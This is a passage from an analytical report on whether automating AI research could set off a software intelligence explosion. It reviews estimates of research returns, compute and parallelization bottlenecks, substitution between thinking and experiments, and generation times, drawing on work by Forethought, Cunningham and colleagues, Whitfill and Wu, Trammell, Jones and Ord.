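
The count of authors could instead overstate the growth of research effort. It is drawn only from papers that a database classifies under both computer vision and deep learning, a method that was still new to the field in 2012. If many of these authors had already been doing useful work in neighbouring fields, true research effort grew more slowly than the count. If it grew at half the measured rate, r would be about 2.9.

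### From image recognition to language models

Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate of r, about 1.4, and adjusts it for what the data omit. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Forethought allows up to a doubling of r for these gains and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

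As a rough check, it looks at algorithms in general. Their median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while US programming jobs and computing degrees grew by around 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. But jobs and degrees are very indirect measures of research on algorithms, and most programmers do no such research.

Forethought then lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and the threshold of 1 is still well inside the range.

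*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the central values range from 1.2 to 1.9. The three 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1.

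These estimates again measure research effort by the number of people who have published in each field. This count misses contributions from other fields and gives an inexperienced co-author the same weight as a leading researcher. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments would now be the best way to improve that data.

### Counting computing power as an input

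AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so their work depends on computing power as well as people. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If experiments contributed to progress, dividing progress by the number of researchers credits researchers with gains that came partly from computing.

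Suppose that each year algorithmic efficiency triples, research staff double, and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. All three figures are within the range of published estimates. The table shows how r changes when the growth rates of staff and computing power are averaged, weighted by their shares of spending.

| Staff's share of research spending | Yearly growth of research input | r | Effective r if only staff increase |
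|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0-fold | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Half | 2.6-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| One third | 2.8-fold | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Counting computing power lowers r in this example because computing power has grown faster than staff. If staff had tripled each year, counting it would lower r only from 1 to 0.95 when staff account for a third of spending.

The last column matters more for a software-only acceleration. With a fixed number of chips, AI can increase research labour but not the computing power for experiments. If labour is a third of research input, a 1% increase in labour raises total input by a third of a percent, and the return falls to about 0.4. This assumes that labour's weight stays constant as AI labour becomes abundant, which depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

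### How strong the whole loop is

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if doubling software efficiency also doubles effective research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two separate links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems increase research effort. Progress accelerates if

r × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

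They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that research inputs did too. The remaining link then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 on the index, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

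Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold at every point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

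The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Spread over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point. If labour makes up a third of research input, even a 9% gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by only 3%.

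However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gains would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing as models improve. There is some evidence of rapid change. By Anthropic's own measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

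The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The next table recalculates it using the growth rates listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with the rest of the paper's calculation unchanged. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text.

| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
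|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest growth rate, a 9% gain per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on a survey of engineers' opinions and on a growth rate that researchers have not agreed on.

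Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the link from capabilities to research effort without asking engineers. The method multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how well more capable models substitute for more copies. They estimate this measure at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, using data from 2023. Companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold if the value is 0.3, and the whole budget would not quite be enough if it is 0.15.

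They found no data on the actual share, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth that fast also makes past estimates of r less useful, because total research input is then growing much faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithmic progress speeds up to match, r will be lower.

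METR researchers tested more directly what extra spending on AI researchers achieves. They had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human contributors achieve a 1% speedup for about $2,500 of labour. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a single task, but it suggests that the value of additional AI research effort can fall quickly once the easy improvements are gone.

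In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all AI research and r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimate, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

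They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that research effort grows in proportion to software quality, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take 17 months.

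The exact solution also gives 17 months, and the curve would reach infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues do not expect the equation to hold that far. They note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

The result depends on λ as much as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of new ideas by 2.6, although duplicated work should make the increase less than twofold. Estimates of λ for human research are generally lower, and growth models often use 0.75. Software data barely constrain λ. Erdil and colleagues report a 90% range of 0.29 to 6.0 for computer vision. The table varies λ and adjusts β to keep r at 1.39.

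| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 2.5 years | 61,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 4.5 years | 940-million-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 9 years | about 10^18-fold |

With a lower λ, a tenfold acceleration takes longer and requires far more improvement in software. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible on fixed hardware, but a 370-fold gain is much easier to believe than a 940-million-fold one. With a low λ, progress could therefore reach its limits before it became dramatically faster, even though r is above 1.

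The result also depends on the starting speed. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but progress might jump immediately if enough copies of the first systems able to do all AI research run at once. Forethought suggests that software could then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the 17 months would shrink to about four.

A fast start could also produce a large burst of progress when r is below 1. With an r of 0.7 and λ = 1, if the first doubling took a month, the first five would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

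### Biases in the estimates

The most serious reason to think r is too high is that software progress and computing power grew together. Training compute for leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some software improvements are only worthwhile at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones otherwise. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might have found fewer useful improvements, in which case the historical r would overstate the returns in a software-only acceleration.

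Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a related problem. The algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and test. The estimates for pretraining fit this pattern, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If progress on fixed hardware looked like past progress on small models, r would be about 0.4 by the calculation above.

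Researchers may have found improvements for large models because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies had little reason to search for algorithms suited to fixed computing power while their computing power was growing so fast. If that growth stopped, they might redirect their research and find improvements that do not appear in past data. This would reduce the bias, but there is no historical period of fixed computing power in which to measure by how much.

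Other omissions make r too low. Most estimates leave out gains from training after pretraining and from software that lets models use tools. These gains could be large, since estimates of efficiency growth for all stages of training run from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, compared with about threefold for pretraining. Models can also become better researchers in ways that a larger number of weaker researchers could not match. In that case, research effort would grow faster than Chan and colleagues assume.

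Poor measures of research labour could bias estimates of r in either direction. If a narrow count of authors grew faster than the wider group whose work contributed to progress, the estimate is too low, and if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too high. Growth in a company's total headcount can also be misleading, because many new employees may work in sales or support.

Finally, most of the AI estimates use the efficiency of training models, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the efficiency of running them. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If research inputs tripled each year, even a 9-fold yearly improvement would imply an r of 2. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so this figure is too high for software alone.

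## Whether human research parameters hold when AI does the research

Most models of AI-driven growth take λ and β from data on human research and apply them to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues state the assumptions behind this. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort, and assume every part of it affects progress in the same way. Data on human research can then predict what happens when companies add AI researchers, but only if research responds to a hundredfold rise in effort as it did to slow growth in effort in the past, and if AI can replace everything that human research budgets paid for.

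### A ceiling on parallel research

Growth models take a λ that fits a 23-fold rise in US research effort since the 1930s and apply it to increases of a hundredfold or even ten-million-fold within a decade. If λ is constant, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a pair that fits US growth, 1.5 billion times today's research effort would double economy-wide productivity in ten minutes.

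In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to make robots faster or more cheaply. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

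He proposes that research can run short of either effort or *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools for dividing the work and combining the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Similarly, software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more computing power effectively at once.

We can express this idea by adding a ceiling, P, to the idea production function:

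g_A = θ · min(L, P)^λ · A^(−β)

When research effort, L, is below the ceiling, P, this is the usual equation. Above P, extra researchers add nothing until better technology raises the ceiling. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, historical estimates of λ and β describe research below the ceiling and don't measure how high it is.

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in software raises the ceiling by p%. If p is below 1, the number of researchers eventually outgrows the ceiling, and the explosion condition becomes

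r · p > 1

The table uses r = 1.39, the average from the software data, and λ = 0.75. It assumes that the ceiling already limits research and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| p | Rise in the ceiling when software efficiency doubles | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 years |
| 0.9 | 87% | 3.8 years |
| 0.8 | 74% | 8.3 years |
| 0.72 | 65% | Never (growth stays exponential) |
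| 0.5 | 41% | Never (growth slows down) |

An r above 1 is still necessary for acceleration, but it is no longer enough. Trammell expects that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but he objects that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its timing, leaves out p, which researchers have barely studied.

AI research has sequential steps of its own. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. AI researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

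*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more optimistically that multiplying AI researchers could far outweigh the growing difficulty of research. It estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after roughly 15 months at the same cost, apart from spending on additional chips. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort that much. But chipmakers could use that time to improve their tools for dividing up the work, so the same increase in 15 months may achieve less.

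Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving AI teams of different sizes the same problem for the same length of time. In METR's single run on NanoGPT, progress slowed as spending accumulated, but by then the agents had also used up the easy improvements, so the run does not show how much a larger team would have achieved at the start.

### More thinking without more equipment

Bloom and colleagues count spending on laboratories and equipment as research effort, so a λ based on their data may attribute to researchers gains that came from their equipment. AI could multiply the thinking without a matching increase in equipment.

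How much this would help depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to equipment, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of equipment to labour by σ%. Economists call the two inputs *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

Suppose research effort combines thinking and experiments, which start with equal weight. The table shows the factor by which total research effort grows if the amount of thinking rises and the number of experiments stays the same.

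| σ | Thinking rises 100-fold | Thinking rises a million-fold | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If thinking and experiments both rose 100-fold, research effort would rise 100-fold in every row. Economists can therefore estimate σ only from a period in which laboratories changed the ratio of thinking to experiments, not from one in which both grew at the same rate.

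Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for such changes at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, σ should be high.

Their first version measures experiments by the computing power used for research. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing close substitutes. AI researchers could then make up for a lack of chips by designing experiments better or choosing them more carefully.

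The second version counts experiments that are almost as large as the company's biggest models. These models grew so quickly that each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

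If hardware is fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers, the two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ equals 1, it accelerates when r multiplied by the weight of thinking exceeds 1.

They repeated the estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating computing prices. The standard errors in brackets allow for uncertainty in the data.

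| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The results in the first column vary more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe all the results as qualitatively similar. With different computing prices, σ falls just below 1, which reverses the long-run forecast. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is less than one standard error above 1. Values slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress, because at σ = 0.9 research effort could rise several hundredfold before reaching its limit.

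The second column is more stable, but it rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments that each company could run the same every year. The regression can then measure only whether headcount changed with wages and computing prices, after allowing for training computing. It found that headcount responded little, which is weak evidence about how well thinking can replace experiments.

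They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of computing used for research to computing used for training changed over time. Allowing for the size of training runs changed the result of the first version, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The answer depends partly on how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this would not change the explosion condition, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could loosen the limit.

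### Tasks that people still do

A shortage of human work can limit research just as a shortage of equipment can. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) divides research into many tasks that machines or people can do. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on one holds back the whole project. A laboratory with a fixed budget assigns each task to machines or people, whichever can do it more cheaply, and then decides how much to spend on it.

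Suppose machines do a share a of the tasks and are c times as cost-effective at them as people. If σ between tasks is 0.5, his model implies that progress is faster than with people alone by a factor of

1 / (a/√c + 1 − a)²

The table gives this factor for different values of a and c. The last column shows the limit when σ is zero, where extra work on one task cannot make up for any shortage in another.

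| Share of tasks machines do | Machines 10 times as cost-effective | 1,000 times | Machine work is free | Machine work is free, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 61 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 590 | 10,000 | 100 |

When machines do half the tasks, making their work 1,000 times as cost-effective speeds up research less than fourfold. The laboratory then spends most of its budget on the human half, so making machines even cheaper saves little. In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in machines speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If machines do 90% of the tasks, that share is 90% when they have no cost advantage and 22% when they are 1,000 times as cost-effective as humans.

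Historical estimates of λ cannot capture this limit, because they come from a period when people could do every research task. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubled the labour available for every task, whereas additional AI researchers add labour only to the tasks that AI can do.

Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. Jones's model is compatible with this finding, because the limit rises as machines take over more tasks. With σ = 0.5 and free machine work, halving the share of tasks that need people makes research four times as fast, since human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks.

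*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a condition for how fast automation must be for progress to accelerate. Suppose the human share of tasks falls by μ% when software improves by 1%. The remaining human tasks then limit growth in research effort to μ/(1−σ)%. Growth in the number of AI researchers sets a separate limit, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

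With r = 1.39, software progress accelerates only if research effort rises by more than 0.72% for each 1% improvement in software. If σ is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency must therefore automate at least 22% of the remaining human tasks. If σ is zero, it must automate at least 39%. Automation has to continue at that pace, because even a small fixed set of human tasks would eventually stop the acceleration.

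In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 15 interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. One argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. If so, an AI system that produces thousands of reasonable ideas may still need people to choose among them.

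Humans may not make that choice for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of decisions in AI research, where its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models it released in 2025. They also cite a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Neither result shows whether AI can pick the few ideas that matter most, and Anthropic was testing its own model. A later study they cite found that AI systems had weaknesses in both research taste and carrying out research.

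### How AI researchers differ from people

Finding new ideas may be hard partly because human researchers have to learn so much first. Benjamin Jones (2004), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, points out that people can cope by specialising more narrowly, but then each can do less alone. Both effects raise the β estimated from data on human research.

A company has to train an AI system only once before copying it, and one system can know about many fields. Jones expects this to help with discoveries that combine widely scattered knowledge, such as new materials. If the burden of knowledge accounted for half of a β of 2.4 and AI removed that burden, β would fall to 1.2 and r would rise from 0.31 to 0.63. Researchers cannot estimate the burden's actual share of β from growth data, which show only that progress per researcher has fallen.

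AI could also have limits that people do not. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "Abstraction Barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond existing concepts. In that case, AI might quickly find what is possible within current theories and then slow down. A β estimated from human research would be too low for AI after that point, because people have sometimes found new theories when the old ones stopped producing new ideas.

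There are similar arguments on both sides about λ. Trammell notes that copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments without years of training. Moving from human to AI researchers could therefore greatly increase the number who can usefully work at once. He expects a single large jump, after which any further increase in that number would again depend on better coordination.

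Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If 100 researchers try it independently, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If 100 copies all think of the same approach, the chance is still 10%, and λ is effectively zero. Trammell similarly argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

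Real copies vary somewhat, because their outputs are partly random and users can give them different instructions. Trammell thinks AI teams are much less diverse than human teams today but could eventually become more diverse, since developers can retrain AI systems much more easily than anyone can change a human brain. The effective λ could therefore be low for the first large groups of AI researchers and higher for later ones.

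AI researchers can also improve individually. Many models assume that better software only increases the number of equally able AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this growth in numbers a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its research to make each system more intelligent.

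Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone understands these differences well enough to write the right equation for combining people and AI. They propose measuring directly how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. This would include the benefits of copying and the harm from shared mistakes without separating them. Researchers would have to keep measuring as AI changed, because replacing a weak system may have a different effect from replacing a strong one.

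### Returns that change as AI improves

The explosion conditions treat λ and β as constants, but the gap between them could change as software improves. Suppose the gap starts at 0.39, as Chan and colleagues estimated, and shrinks steadily to zero over the next ten doublings of software efficiency. Progress would then peak at about four times its initial speed. If the same measured gap took 20 doublings to disappear, progress would peak at about 15 times its initial speed.

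Cunningham and colleagues describe how returns could fall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, but making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only half. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs.

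Ord generalises the problem by letting progress depend on the level of technology in any way at all:

dA/dt = f(A)

The time A takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, which adds up the time A takes to pass through each level. If the integral is finite, the singularity occurs at a finite date. In the standard models, f(A) is a constant multiplied by a power of A, so any acceleration in the growth rate leads to infinity at a finite date.

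Other forms of f(A) allow acceleration without a singularity. If f(A) is A · log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit as A grows, but ever more slowly. A 1% improvement in technology raises the growth rate by 0.43% at A = 10, by 0.14% at A = 1,000, and by 0.07% at A = 1,000,000. Technology eventually outgrows every exponential curve but remains finite at any given time. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

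He concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. Returns above the threshold today could fall later, and returns below it could rise. He still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling.

His mathematical result is about growth to infinity, which he does not expect to happen. For progress to become ten times as fast, returns need to stay high only until it reaches that speed. If λ = 1.40, getting there takes about 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, so current measurements are reasonably informative. If λ = 0.4 and r is the same, it takes almost 30 doublings, so a forecast of this speedup depends much more on returns that nobody has observed.

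### The time needed for each round of improvement

In the standard equation, each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But a company has to design, train and test a new model before using it for research. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the *generation time*. If this time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can happen by any given date, so technology cannot become infinite by then, however much each round improves it.

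Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Ord uses as an example, shows how much this matters. If computing speed doubles in two years, researchers who run on computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year.

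Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress would accelerate as AI shortened generation times, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally slow as the technology approached its limits. Generation times vary greatly between kinds of improvement. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, while improving pretraining takes months. Developers can change the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

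A delay hardly changes r while growth is steady, so an estimate of r from human research can be correct and still lead to a wrong forecast once growth accelerates. At the end of the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks. If each new model still took two months to develop, it would have to be about 15 times as efficient as the one before to keep up that pace.
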